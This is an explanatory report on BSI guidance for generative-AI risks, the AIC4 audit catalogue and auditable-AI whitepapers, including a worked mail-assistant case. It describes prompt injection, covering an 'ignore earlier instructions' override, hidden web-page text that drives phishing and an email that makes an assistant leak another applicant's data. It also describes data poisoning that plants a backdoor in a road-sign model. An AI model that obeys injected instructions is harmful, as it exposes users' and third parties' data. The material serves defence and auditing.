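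In an evasion attack, the attacker uses the input to get around the model's rules. Users can do this themselves through direct prompt manipulation (R26). In the BSI's example, a manufacturer has instructed a chatbot to write only what is factually correct. The chatbot refuses to write an article claiming that cats are dogs, but complies when the user tells it to ignore its earlier instructions. The BSI calls this a *prompt injection* if the safeguard consists of written instructions, and *jailbreaking* if developers trained it into the model.

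(The document calls the use of written instructions "instruction-tuning", which can confuse readers who know the research literature. There, the term usually means additional training on examples of instructions and answers.)

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim. The attack works like this:

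1. An application puts together a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and some outside material, such as a web page or an email.
2. The model receives all of this as text. It has no reliable way of telling which parts are commands and which parts it should only read.
3. Someone who controls the outside material has put an instruction into it.
4. The model may follow that instruction, even if it contradicts the operator or the user.
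5. The damage depends on what the application allows the model to see and do.

Ordinary software can often keep commands and data apart. A programmer can send a database a fixed command and, separately, the name a customer typed into a form. If the customer types a database command instead, the database still treats it as a name. Language models lack this separation, and much of their usefulness comes from following instructions written in ordinary language.

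In July 2023 the BSI issued a security warning about indirect prompt injections. The English version, BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), calls them an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. In version 2.0, Alt and colleagues state that there is currently no way to prevent such manipulation completely and reliably.

One of the BSI's examples is a web page with white text on a white background. A visitor asks a browser assistant to summarise the page, and the hidden text tells the assistant to get the visitor to enter an email address. The attacker collects the addresses for later phishing.

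In another example, a software developer uploads a 20-page datasheet for a mobile game to a forum, with an instruction in the middle to recommend the game as exciting and cheap. Some teenagers ask an LLM to search the forum for a new game, and it recommends this one, although similar games are free. The instruction is in ordinary type, so a filter for invisible characters would not find it, and hardly anyone reads the page it is on.

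According to the BSI, language models are particularly vulnerable when they process information from insecure sources. The consequences can be very serious if the model also has access to sensitive information and that information can get out. Designers can use these three conditions as a quick check. For example, an assistant that summarises public web pages and has no access to anything else can give bad advice, but it can't leak sensitive information.

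### A mail assistant in a public authority

Suppose a city's housing benefit office receives 2,000 emails a day and wants help from an assistant that runs on a language model in a provider's cloud. It summarises each email and its attachments for a clerk, looks up the applicant's file and drafts a reply. Under the original plan, it also sends routine replies by itself.

The office goes through the BSI's list and finds several risks that apply:

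- The provider may be able to read the emails or use them for training (R2). The BSI points out that this risk covers all emails that an LLM manages for someone.
- The summary may contain a wrong deadline (R4), and the clerk may believe it (R8).
- The searchable archive may reveal its contents to someone who steals the embeddings (R23), and an outsider may get the assistant to disclose stored files (R25).
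- If the office adds incoming emails to the archive, a manipulated one could influence answers months later (R18).
- An email may contain instructions for the assistant (R28).

R28 is the most serious risk because all the dangerous conditions are present: anyone can email the office, and the assistant can read confidential files and send emails. An attacker could email an instruction to include another applicant's income details in the reply. If the assistant obeyed, it would send those details before any clerk had seen the message.

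The cross-reference table marks twelve countermeasures against R28. These five are the most useful for the office:

| Measure | Strength | What the office does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| M12, check inputs | Should | Filters out emails with invisible text or suspicious commands | An instruction looks like part of a normal letter |
| M13, check outputs | Option | Shows summaries as plain text, without active links or external images | The text itself is false |
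| M17, limit rights | Should | Removes the right to send or delete emails | A clerk sends a manipulated draft |
| M19, log and monitor | Can | Records which emails and files the assistant used for each draft | The office notices the damage too late |
| M20, review outputs | Should, if the consequences may be critical | Has a clerk compare each draft with the email and the file | The clerk stops reading carefully |

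#### Why the filter is not enough

How useful an input filter is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly stops 1% of harmless emails. At 2,000 emails a day, the clerks have to check about 20 false alarms every working day and see a real attack about once every ten weeks. They may well get used to releasing whatever the filter stops.

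The attacker can also try again, and another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 attempts and 90% for 45. Real attempts are not independent, since an identical copy of a blocked email will probably fail too, but an attacker can change the wording each time.

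Under M12, the BSI also suggests that the application automatically enclose the user's input, here the clerk's request, in random characters or special HTML tags. These markers help the model distinguish the request from instructions that someone has put into an email. This makes an attack harder, but the model still has to interpret the markers correctly.

The BSI also lists limiting access to the model (M15) as a measure against R28. As part of this, it suggests temporarily blocking users whose inputs the filters repeatedly reject, but that does little here because the users are the clerks. The attacker has no account to block and can write from a new address.

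#### Taking rights away

The BSI's more effective measures limit what a successful attack can do. If an assistant has no technical permission to send emails, no instruction can make it send one. The BSI recommends restricting rights to the necessary minimum (M17). It adds that operators can require the user's consent before a critical action, for example with a confirmation button, and can show the passage that triggered the action.

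Information can still leak after the send function is removed. The BSI mentions attacks that leak information when an application displays an image from an outside server, so the office shows summaries as plain text.

It should also limit which files the assistant can open. While the assistant is working on one applicant's email, the search software should return only that applicant's file, so that the model has no other files to disclose. The BSI recommends a system of roles and rights for document searches (M14). It warns against putting these restrictions into written instructions for the model, such as "Never disclose other people's files", because attackers can get around such instructions.

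The cross-reference table does not link M14 to R25 or R28, although access rights in the search limit how much an attacker can extract. The BSI says the table is not exhaustive, and an office that used only the table would miss one of its best protections.

#### What the office has to accept

With these measures in place, a manipulated email can no longer make the assistant send another applicant's data on its own. It can still distort the summary, for instance by making an application look urgent or leaving out an inconvenient fact, and it can put a false statement into a draft. If someone writes in an applicant's name, the assistant may also prepare a reply with that applicant's real data, so the clerk still has to check who sent the email.

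The last protection is therefore a person who reads carefully, and automation bias makes that less likely. The table lists only explainability (M2) and raising awareness (M16) as measures against this bias. The office could add a check by occasionally putting errors into drafts and counting how many the clerks find. If they find 18 out of 20, the head of the office has a rough figure to use when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, although clerks who know about the check may read more carefully than usual.

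The confidentiality risk (R2) remains, because none of the technical limits on the assistant prevents the provider from reading the emails that the office sends to its cloud. The office has to address this in the contract, remove personal data before sending the emails or run a model on its own hardware. It also needs legal advice on data protection, because the BSI document expressly does not cover data protection law.

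### Later papers on more specific systems

The BSI has since covered parts of this field in separate papers, two of which Alt and colleagues date to 2024. In one, on how AI changes the threat from cyberattacks, the BSI concludes that language models make it easier to get started with malicious activity and increase the reach and speed of attacks. Defenders may also become more productive, but the agency expects that they will have to introduce countermeasures faster and on a larger scale.

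The other is *AI Coding Assistants*, a set of recommendations the BSI wrote with its French counterpart, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI). It covers the opportunities and risks of programming assistants and concrete ways to reduce the risks. Version 2.0 of the general risk assessment refers to it for security flaws in generated code and for invented packages. A development team will find the specialised paper more useful than R6 and R15, which describe these problems only briefly.

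The BSI and ANSSI have also written jointly about zero-trust design for systems that use language models. Zero trust is an established idea in IT security. The system checks every request, and no user, device or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. In the mail assistant example, the file server would check whether the clerk may open this file for this case, even if the request came from the office's own assistant. A manipulated model would then have no more rights than the clerk using it.

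*Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, which Paganini reported on in November 2025, covers the most difficult part of the general document. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from a German crime prevention congress, summarises the approach. The BSI classifies attacks by their aim, mechanism, disguise (if any), entry point, target component and the attacker's position. It then combines countermeasures with design patterns for a robust architecture. The contents come from public sources, and the BSI mainly organised them. Hussain's *BSI*, a blog post on a vendor's website, lists structured prompts and minimal rights for a model's actions among the basic measures.

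This way of describing an attack would help the housing benefit office, because the term "indirect prompt injection" could refer to very different events. A tester who reads "an outsider without an account uses the text of an email to make the assistant disclose a file" knows where to start and what counts as a success for the attacker.

The general risk assessment also covers systems that act through tools, but across several entries. R3 mentions unwanted purchases and deleted emails, R16 covers executing generated code, R28 includes emails sent from the victim's account, and M17 recommends limited rights. None of the 28 risks is specifically about an agent that plans a long series of steps, or about several agents that pass text to each other. In such a chain, one manipulated document could affect every later step, and a user asked to confirm at the end might see only a harmless-looking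 last action.

### What a risk analysis still has to add

The BSI calls its document a possible basis for a systematic risk analysis and leaves the analysis to each organisation. It warns that its lists are incomplete, that particular applications may have further risks, and that some risk may remain even if an organisation implements every measure. Part of that risk is inherent in the models, and removing it would also limit what they can do.

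The document gives no likelihoods and no scale for damage. This is reasonable, because the harm from an indirect prompt injection can vary greatly between organisations. But the document does not explain how an organisation could estimate these values. Two authorities with identical assistants could therefore both claim to have followed the BSI even if one rated a risk "rare" and the other rated it "frequent".

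The cross-reference table does not help readers set priorities either. Every mark looks the same, whether a measure makes an attack less likely, limits the damage or does only a little of either. Indirect prompt injection has twelve marks and model theft (R24) has five. A reader could conclude that prompt injection is easier to control than model theft, although the BSI says nobody can reliably prevent it.

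The three model types also leave out models that take images as input and answer in text. The document defines language models as systems that turn text into text, and image and video generators as systems that produce images and videos. A model that reads a scanned letter and answers in text fits none of these definitions, yet an office with many scanned attachments would buy such a model. The BSI does mention that attackers can place instructions in images, but it describes indirect prompt injection only for language models, so the office has to work out for itself that the attack also applies to its model.

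According to M11, organisations should test language models together with all the interfaces of the surrounding system, paying particular attention to jailbreaks and prompt injections. They should consider *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, and repeat their tests when new attacks become known. The BSI does not specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the testers should be or how many successful attacks are too many, and these missing thresholds matter most to an auditor. It refers to AIC4 for managing training data and checking their quality, but not in the measures against prompt injection, even though AIC4 is among the catalogues it recommends in general.

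The office could write the missing criteria itself, and some would be much easier to check than others. For example, "The assistant's account has no permission to send emails" is a statement about ordinary software, so an auditor can look at the settings, try to send an email and get a clear result. That result remains valid until someone changes the permissions, whatever an attacker writes.

"The assistant does not follow instructions in emails" is a statement about the model, so the auditor can only test it on a sample. If none of 300 manipulated emails succeeds, the true success rate for emails of that kind is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by 300). But attackers can invent a new kind of email the day after the test, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

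## AIC4: the criteria catalogue for AI cloud services

The housing benefit office had to write its own criteria because the BSI's risk assessment of generative AI doesn't contain any. The BSI had already published criteria for machine-learning services in the cloud, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, on 2 February 2021. It calls the catalogue an initial result of its AI centre's work. According to the abstract, the criteria set a baseline level of security that independent auditors can reliably assess. "Reliably" may be too strong, since the BSI says in its FAQ that it is still an open question how far anyone can audit robustness and explainability, two of the catalogue's main subjects.

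A cloud provider and its customer each have to analyse their own risks, but the customer usually can't see how the provider protects the service. The BSI wrote AIC4 so that an audit report would give the customer that information.

### Which services it fits

The BSI wrote AIC4 with deep neural networks, random forests and boosting in mind. In a random forest, many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, vote on the result. In boosting, developers train a series of small models, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Typical uses are sorting images and processing text or speech.

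An AIC4 audit is voluntary. The BSI suggests that a provider consider applying AIC4 if its service uses machine learning intensively or in places that could affect the service's security. It suggests the same if customers need to know how the service uses machine learning to judge whether it suits them. A storage service that uses machine learning only to group holiday photographs would probably meet neither condition, but one that uses it to detect stolen accounts would meet at least one.

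Two methods are not an explicit focus of the catalogue:

- In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send the provider only the changes to its weights. The provider never sees the training photographs, so it can't check their quality or origin in the usual way.
- In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. There may be no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect.

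The BSI says that parts of the criteria still apply to both but need adapting. On the same page, it promises to deal with these methods when it revises the catalogue, but also says it has decided not to update the catalogue.

### How it builds on C5

AIC4 contains only AI-specific criteria and relies on C5 for the rest. A customer usually needs a report for each catalogue, because an AIC4 report alone could cover a well-tested model that runs on a badly protected server.

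It is less clear whether the other catalogue has to be C5. A Microsoft-sponsored comparative study from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), treats compliance with C5 as a prerequisite. The BSI also calls C5 a prerequisite but adds that providers could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue.

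This saves work for providers that already have a C5 report. Cognigy's *The 7 action areas for auditing according to AIC4* quotes Hendrik Reese of the audit firm PwC as saying that auditors can concentrate on the AI and refer to existing C5 controls for matters such as operations. But AIC4 extends the 2020 edition of C5, which C5:2026 is replacing. Unless the BSI publishes a conversion table, providers and auditors will have to work out for themselves which new criteria correspond to the old ones.

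### The seven areas

Mock and colleagues name 39 criteria in seven areas. (They write of eight areas, probably because they also count the preliminary criteria, which refer to C5.)

| Area | Criteria | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness (SR) | 7 | Assess AI-specific attacks, test against them and take countermeasures |
| Performance and functionality (PF) | 10 | Set performance goals, choose and train a suitable model, monitor it, and let people change its decisions |
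| Reliability (RE) | 6 | Plan resources, log requests, handle incidents, and back up data and models |
| Data quality (DQ) | 6 | Set requirements for data in development and operation, and check the selection, labels and split |
| Data management (DM) | 4 | Control access to data, record where they came from and judge their credibility |
| Explainability (EX) | 2 | Work out how much explanation the service needs, and test it |
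| Bias (BI) | 4 | Look for bias, measure it, reduce it and keep checking |

Some areas depend on each other. After a security incident, for example, the provider has to add a new threat scenario based on it to its risk assessment. If someone floods the map service with altered photographs, the next assessment should include that attack.

The performance criteria cover ordinary quality rather than attacks, but the choice of metric matters here too. Cognigy, which sells chatbot and voice assistant software, says the catalogue proposes accuracy, sensitivity and error rate, among other metrics. Suppose the map service reads 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a 30 sign. It reads all 50 as 80 and everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 95% and its error rate 5%, so it just meets a release threshold of 95% accuracy, even though its sensitivity for 30 signs, the share of them it recognises, is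 zero.

Bias has a narrower meaning in AIC4 than in most discussions of AI. The BSI says it has no mandate to make statements on ethical or moral issues, so it considers only bias that affects information security. For example, a service that compares a customer's face with a passport photograph may accept the wrong face more often for older women if its developers used few pictures of them. This is a security problem because an impostor can exploit it. If the service instead rejected genuine older women more often, that would be unfair to them, but it is less certain that the BSI's criteria would cover it. Cognigy nevertheless lists equal treatment of users regardless of origin or dialect among the benefits of meeting the criteria.

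The catalogue also does not cover data protection law. DM-02 requires the provider to control who can access the training data, and the risk assessment must cover attacks that extract data from a model. An auditor can confirm both without finding out whether the provider was allowed to collect the data.

### One threat, from the risk register to the report

The BSI gives risk management as an example of how the two catalogues fit together. Criterion OIS-06 in C5 requires the provider to have systematic risk management. SR-02 in AIC4 builds on this by requiring the provider to include AI-specific attacks in it.

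OIS-06 alone would not be enough for the road-sign service. Its provider could have an excellent risk register covering fire, power cuts and stolen passwords without ever having considered that someone might put a sticker on a sign. Under SR-02, an auditor can object to that gap.

The table shows how each of the seven SR criteria applies to the threat. The criteria names come from Mock and colleagues, and the numbers follow the order of their list, which is consistent with the BSI's references to SR-02 and DM-02. The service details are invented.

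| Criterion | Type | What the provider does | What the auditor inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-01, continuous assessment of security threats and countermeasures | Process | Reviews new attacks and defences every month | The monthly notes |
| SR-02, risk exposure assessment | Process | Rates evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks in the risk register | The ratings and the reasons for them |
| SR-03, regular risk exposure assessment | Process | Repeats the rating every year and after major changes | Dates, and what changed between versions |
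| SR-04, testing learning pipeline robustness | Test | Trains a copy of the model on data it has poisoned itself | The test plan, the altered data and the results |
| SR-05, testing of model robustness | Test | Attacks each new version with altered photographs | The attack settings and logs |
| SR-06, implementation of countermeasures | Action | Changes the training and the data checks | Change records and repeated tests |
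| SR-07, residual risk mitigation | Action | Limits the harm from attacks that still succeed | Who decided what, and when |

The tests in the middle of the table are the most demanding part. Mock and colleagues explain that the provider has to use specially designed attacks, for instance with manipulated training data or inputs.

For SR-04, the map service's engineers take a copy of the training data, add a yellow square to 500 photographs of signs that read 30, and label them as 80. They train a model on this copy and show it 200 new photographs of 30 signs with the same square. The model reads 184 of them as 80, so the backdoor works and the existing data checks did not stop it. The engineers then require a second person to confirm labels from new contributors. When they repeat the experiment, the model misreads only six of the 200 photographs.

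For SR-05, the company attacks the finished model. The model reads 970 of 1,000 unaltered photographs correctly, but only 610 after an attack program changes each pixel by up to 3% of its range. For SR-06, the company retrains the model on manipulated examples. The retrained model reads 880 of the attacked photographs and 955 of the unaltered ones correctly. The company had set a threshold of 85% correct under attack, so it releases the new version.

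Attacks still succeed on 120 of 1,000 photographs. To deal with this under SR-07, the provider compares every new reading with the speed limit already on the map and sends any change to a person. It also tells customers not to use the service without this check.

#### What the report says

For SR-05, the control in the report might be "The provider attacks every new version before release and blocks it if fewer than 85% of readings are correct." The auditor selects four of the year's 24 releases, inspects their logs and repeats the test on one of the four releases. If one of the four logs is missing, the auditor records a deviation in the report.

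The auditor's sample can also miss a skipped test. If the engineers skipped the test for one of the 24 releases, a random sample of four has a one in six chance of including that release. A customer who reads "no deviations" therefore knows only that the procedure worked in the releases the auditor checked.

### Who sets the threshold

The first three SR criteria require a process, SR-04 and SR-05 require a test, and the last two require the provider to act on what it has learned. None sets a pass mark. Mock and colleagues say that the BSI does not specify concrete metrics and target values, and that the requirements have to be made more precise for each use. This is consistent with Cognigy's claim about proposed metrics if those metrics are suggestions in the notes accompanying each criterion.

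So the provider chooses the attack, its strength and the score. Suppose another map company allows changes of only 1% per pixel and requires 95% correct readings. Its model reaches 96%, which looks better than the first service's 88%, but it might reach only 40% against changes of 3%. Both companies can meet SR-05, and a customer who compares only the percentages would then pick the weaker model.

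There are good reasons to leave the numbers open. One threshold can't suit every use. If the catalogue prescribed a specific attack for testing, that attack would become outdated, and providers could train their models to withstand only that one. But the BSI could still have required a minimum description of each test or set different levels for different uses.

Customers can sometimes set the threshold themselves, because one of the performance criteria covers whether the provider meets the performance requirements agreed in its contract. If a car manufacturer's contract requires "at least 90% correct under this attack", the auditor can check the test log against a figure the customer set. A customer that accepts the provider's standard terms, as a small town might, can't set a threshold this way.

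### Explainability: the provider decides what is needed

The provider has even more discretion over explainability. EX-01 requires it to analyse how much explanation its service needs, and EX-02 covers testing the explanations. According to the BSI, the provider must take suitable measures only if its own analysis shows they are needed.

For example, the map company might decide that its service needs no explanations because anyone can look at the photograph and see whether the sign shows 30 or 80. An auditor could accept that, but would find it harder to accept the same decision from a provider whose service rates loan applications. A bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and a score of 412 doesn't explain much. The provider could still argue that explaining the decision is the bank's job, since the provider doesn't know how the bank uses the score.

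Because the provider's decisions shape these criteria so much, the BSI asks for special transparency. The report has to document the need for explanation, the measures and their limits. In the loan example, the bank would at least learn before signing the contract that the provider saw no need for explanations. It could then ask for them or choose another provider.

According to the BSI, an audited service need not provide explanations if the provider has analysed whether they are needed and documented the result. Cognigy describes a stricter rule, under which the algorithms' decisions must be comprehensible and outsiders must be able to evaluate the information about the model. A customer who relied on Cognigy's summary would expect explanations from every audited service.

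### The difference from ALTAI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, wrote a questionnaire to help companies assess their own AI systems, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It covers ecological, ethical, legal and technical matters.

The BSI describes ALTAI as a list of questions that nobody can formally check in an audit. AIC4 covers much less, but an auditor from another firm examines the answers. A company could write "no explanation needed" for EX-01 in either document, but in an AIC4 audit, the auditor asks how it reached that conclusion, and the customer can read the result.

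The BSI sees AIC4 and ALTAI as complementary. If a company builds a rented image classifier into its own product, only the classifier's provider knows the answers to ALTAI's questions about attacks on the model. The company can take those answers from the provider's AIC4 report, but it still has to answer the other questions itself, such as how the product affects jobs or the environment.

Mock and colleagues go further and say that AIC4 basically reflects the expert group's requirements, adapted to cloud services. That is a fair description for robustness, data and transparency. But the expert group also asks about societal and environmental well-being, which none of AIC4's seven areas covers, and about non-discrimination, which AIC4 covers only where bias affects security.

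### Does an audit only test paperwork?

One objection is that a provider can meet most of these criteria with good documentation. It could review threats every month, keep a tidy register, test the model with a weak attack and record the result. The auditor would find everything in order, but the model could still fail against a serious attacker.

This objection has some merit. Mock and colleagues make a related point about certified AI management systems, which organise how a company develops and supervises its AI. They consider such a certificate helpful but not sufficient for assuring the AI system itself, which also needs more detailed technical requirements and tests. AIC4 does cover more than company organisation, because SR-04 and SR-05 require attacks on the actual training process and model. The objection applies most where the provider chooses how strong those attacks are.

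*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors start with a clearly defined robustness claim rather than whatever test is available. For the map service, the claim could be that it still reads at least 85% of speed limits correctly if an attacker changes each pixel by no more than 3%. An auditor can then check whether the test supports the claim, and a customer can judge whether the claim is useful to them. AIC4 allows a provider to work this way, but it also allows one to start with a convenient test and describe the result as robustness.

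The BSI regards an AIC4 audit report as information for customers' own risk analysis. It says that the existence of a report does not necessarily mean that the service's robustness, performance or data quality is appropriate for a particular use. How useful the report is depends on how the customer intends to use the service, how qualified and independent the auditors are, and how complete the report is. The catalogue recommends qualifications for auditors, but the BSI does not recommend particular firms.

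There is also a good argument for auditing the process. Mock and colleagues point out that cloud providers change their AI services at short intervals, so a single assessment may not be appropriate. If the map company releases 24 versions a year, even an excellent laboratory test of one version covers only what customers use for about two weeks. An audit covering the whole year examines each version less thoroughly, but it can show whether the company keeps testing. There is no agreement yet on how long a test result for an AI system stays valid.

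The BSI's answer is convincing for a customer with a full report and someone who can read it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements* also wants findings to remain traceable to the evidence and the conditions tested, with any limits on evidence or access stated openly. For SR-05, a customer would need at least:

- the version of the model that the provider tested
- the type of attack, its strength and what the attacker was allowed to know
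- the number of photographs, and the results before and after the attack
- the attacks that the provider left out, and why

With these details, the car manufacturer can see that a 3% change per pixel is a poor substitute for a sticker and run its own test. A report containing only "The provider regularly tests the robustness of its model. No deviations" would give the manufacturer no basis for deciding, and the objection would be justified even if every statement in the report were true.

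Even a detailed report helps only customers who understand it. The housing benefit office from the previous section may not employ anyone who knows whether an attack is strong or weak. For such customers, a fixed minimum for robustness would be more useful than extra information, but AIC4 doesn't set one.

### Who has had an audit

It is hard to find out how many providers have used the catalogue, because the BSI doesn't receive the reports. The known cases come mainly from the companies' own announcements, which are evidence that an audit took place but not of how robust the service is.

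The clearest case is a pair of related audits. Cognigy's *AIC4 Tested* reports that PwC examined Cognigy.AI, a platform for building chatbots and voice assistants. Deutsche Telekom, which sells the platform as part of its Conversational AI Suite, says it was one of the first companies to have such a platform checked against AIC4. One of the chatbots involved is Bonni, the mascot of a Bonn basketball club, who answers questions about tickets and players.

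In the Telekom article, T Cloud Public's *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog*, product manager Waldemar Mach says that only services on C5-compliant infrastructure can undergo the audit. His description is stricter than the BSI's own account. He also says the company will have the audit repeated regularly.

Customers can configure these chatbots themselves, and a club that adds its own questions and answers changes how its bot behaves. The club would have to check the system description to see whether the auditor examined only the platform or also bots that customers have set up. The report's coverage might differ for a bot that Telekom's staff build and train for a customer.

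The companies describe the result in stronger terms than the BSI does:

| What the company says | What the BSI says |
|---|---|
| Cognigy.AI is "Officially Certified" (Cognigy) | There is no certification procedure for AIC4 |
| A "BSI report" confirms the security of the bots (T Cloud Public) | The BSI takes no part in the audits and does not evaluate the reports |
| The platform has gained "Trustworthy AI status" (Cognigy) | Customers have to judge whether the service suits their use |

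The last claim comes from Cognigy's *Trustworthy AI*, a whitepaper download page. PwC's audit may have been thorough, but a buyer who sees "BSI" and "certified" together could easily think that a federal agency had tested the chatbot.

Alibaba Cloud (2023) lists AIC4 under Germany, next to C5, in an overview of more than 120 "security compliance qualifications". This suggests that the catalogue is used to some extent outside Germany. A customer would still have to ask which of Alibaba's AI services the audit covered, and for what period.

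Audit firms have an interest in promoting AIC4. KPMG presents it as a way for providers to demonstrate the security, robustness and governance of their machine-learning services in line with the AI Act. An AIC4 report could supply some useful evidence, for example on tests against manipulated data. But the catalogue is older than the Act and covers a narrower field, so a provider of a high-risk system could not rely on it alone.

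#### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, an international industry association, has its own set of controls for AI, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). On 22 June 2026 it released *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, which contains assessment procedures for auditors. According to *BSI AIC4*, a page by the software vendor KYE Protocol, the association has mapped its matrix to AIC4 and other frameworks.

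Such a mapping shows which controls cover similar subjects. It could save a provider from collecting the same log files twice, but a provider that meets one set does not necessarily meet the other. For instance, if an AICM control requires "regular adversarial testing", a provider might match it to SR-05 and forget that SR-04 also requires an attack on the training process.

The same vendor page claims that KYE Protocol covers 67% of AIC4. This figure means little because it is based on only three requirements, two of which the product enforces, whereas Mock and colleagues count 39 criteria in the catalogue. The vendor does say that it leaves out criteria on operating the cloud platform and on the training environment, which include much of what AIC4 is about.

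### Why the BSI has not updated it

The current version of AIC4 dates from 2021. The BSI says it wrote the catalogue partly to discuss German and European ideas about trustworthy AI with international partners and to contribute to international standards. The agency has decided to leave the catalogue unchanged because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving quickly. It still asks for feedback and hopes AIC4 will help develop European certification schemes.

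This is a reasonable explanation for not issuing a new edition every year. Frequent changes would make reports from different years hard to compare, and a German catalogue that differed from a later international standard would mean double work for providers. But nearly six years is a long time in this field, and providers now sell language models that read emails and operate other software, uses that go well beyond the typical ones in the FAQ.

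The SR criteria are less dated than that list of uses. SR-01 requires a provider to keep looking for new threats, so one that offers a mail assistant in 2026 could hardly justify leaving indirect prompt injection out of its risk assessment. It could take the threat from the BSI's paper on generative AI, enter it under SR-02 and test for it under SR-05. The auditor would still have to decide whether a test with 20 emails was enough. The BSI has put new audit criteria in a separate framework, the A5 draft of July 2026.

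## Towards Auditable AI Systems: the whitepapers with TÜV and Fraunhofer HHI

In its FAQ on AIC4, the BSI left open how far anyone can audit the robustness and explainability of an AI system. Since 2020 it has worked on that question with the TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. The TÜV-Verband represents the German technical inspection companies, which most people know from regular car checks. The HHI researches methods for explaining the decisions of neural networks.

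The three organisations held a workshop in Berlin and online on 6 October 2020. The resulting whitepaper of May 2021, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021), reviewed what an auditor could examine at the time. After another workshop on 26 October 2021, a paper with the same main title (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) proposed a way of measuring progress.

Nine of the 2021 whitepaper's 22 authors worked for the TÜV association or a TÜV company, and five for the BSI. The paper found no generally accepted criteria, methods or tools for AI audits. This finding is somewhat more credible because the TÜV companies, which put their names to the paper, would earn money from such audits.

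### What stands in the way of an audit

The road-sign example illustrated some of the obstacles, such as the vast number of possible inputs and the weights that nobody can interpret. In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues added that training doesn't follow a standard procedure. A developer chooses a network, data, a learning algorithm and settings, checks the intermediate results, and starts again until the performance is good enough. Much of this depends on intuition and experience. An inspector can check a bridge against its structural calculations, but no equivalent document explains why each parameter in a network of 100 million has its value.

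The paper divides the life of an AI system into five phases, although developers go back and forth between them:

| Phase | What makes an audit difficult |
|---|---|
| Planning | Formal definitions of the task and its environment are often missing |
| Data | Developers gather data from many sources, often without strict quality standards |
| Training | There is no standard procedure, and ready-made models may bring backdoors with them |
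| Evaluation | Testers can try only a small part of the possible inputs |
| Operation | The environment changes, and attackers adapt to the defences |

The AI model is usually only one part of a larger system. Engineers who work on functional safety start by estimating how likely a failure is and how serious its consequences would be. The group recommends doing the same for AI, and notes that the analysis may lead to a decision not to use AI.

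If nobody can guarantee that an AI system will operate correctly, one might accept a system that at least performs better than people. The group warns that averages can mislead here and gives the example of skin cancer detection for Black people. Suppose doctors find 90% of cancers whatever the patient's skin colour, while a model finds 95% in the nine tenths of patients with light skin and 70% in the others. The model finds 92.5% on average, but in the smaller group it misses three times as many cancers as doctors do.

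### When the system or its surroundings change

A map service that reads speed limits from photographs can become less accurate even if nobody changes its model. If towns replace painted speed limits with LED displays, new photographs no longer resemble the training data. This is called drift. The model is usually retrained to correct it, which creates a new version that needs new tests.

Developers can get by with less data if they adapt an existing model. The paper mentions the control unit of an artificial limb, which has to keep working when its sensors shift slightly. But developers must make strong assumptions about what can change if they want to guarantee the adapted model's accuracy without a large amount of data.

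In *online learning*, the model updates itself with each new piece of data. It must learn new information without losing old knowledge it still needs, and by 2021 researchers had managed to balance the two efficiently only for simple models. Online learning makes auditing difficult because the model's behavior may change after the audit. Attackers can also feed it false examples while it runs. The 2021 paper raises the question of when and how often to evaluate such a system, but gives no interval.

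### What a mathematical proof covers

Verification goes further than testing because it aims to prove that a model gives no unwanted output for every input in a range, including untested ones. The best-known approach, *abstract interpretation*, represents an infinite set of inputs as a finite shape, calculates how each layer of the network changes that shape, and checks the result.

A tiny network shows the difficulty. The brightness x of a pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Neuron A outputs x, neuron B outputs x − 0.1, and the model outputs "30" if A − B is above zero. The difference is always 0.1, so the model always outputs "30".

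A simple verification program keeps only the range of each neuron, which is 0.4 to 0.6 for A and 0.3 to 0.5 for B. From these ranges, A − B could be anything from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The program can't rule out a negative value, so it fails to prove that the reading is stable, even though it is. A better program also records that B is always 0.1 below A, and its proof succeeds. But tracking such relations in a large network takes a lot of computing time. A proof may therefore fail because of the program's limits, even when the model is stable.

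In 2021, complete guarantees were possible only for small and medium-sized networks. Most work dealt with image classifiers and limited changes to each input value. Research on rotated or shifted images had just begun.

Formal verification also has a more basic limit, because researchers can most easily prove *pointwise robustness*, which concerns one particular input and small changes to it. A proof for 1,000 photographs of road signs covers those photographs and slight variations of them, but not the different photographs a car will take in use. Berghoff and colleagues concluded that a full audit by formal verification was not possible.

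### Standards and structured arguments

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, does not fully apply to AI systems. Standards bodies were working on documents on the robustness of neural networks and the safety of machine learning, but the group still saw a considerable need for "product testing", meaning technical tests of the AI system itself.

For cases without a suitable standard, the paper recommends a method called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). For the map service it could look like this:

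- Claim: Dirt on road signs does not lead to wrong speed limits on the map.
- Evidence: The model read 962 of 1,000 signs with a grey patch correctly, and a person checks every changed limit.
- Argument: The patches resemble real dirt closely enough, and the person will notice most of the remaining errors.

Writing out the argument this way exposes its weak point. An auditor may accept both pieces of evidence and still object that wet leaves look nothing like a grey patch. The group suggests adding counterclaims so that assessors keep asking why a system might be unsafe, instead of only looking for evidence that it is safe. CAE still requires judgement, and a well-written case may persuade assessors more than its evidence justifies.

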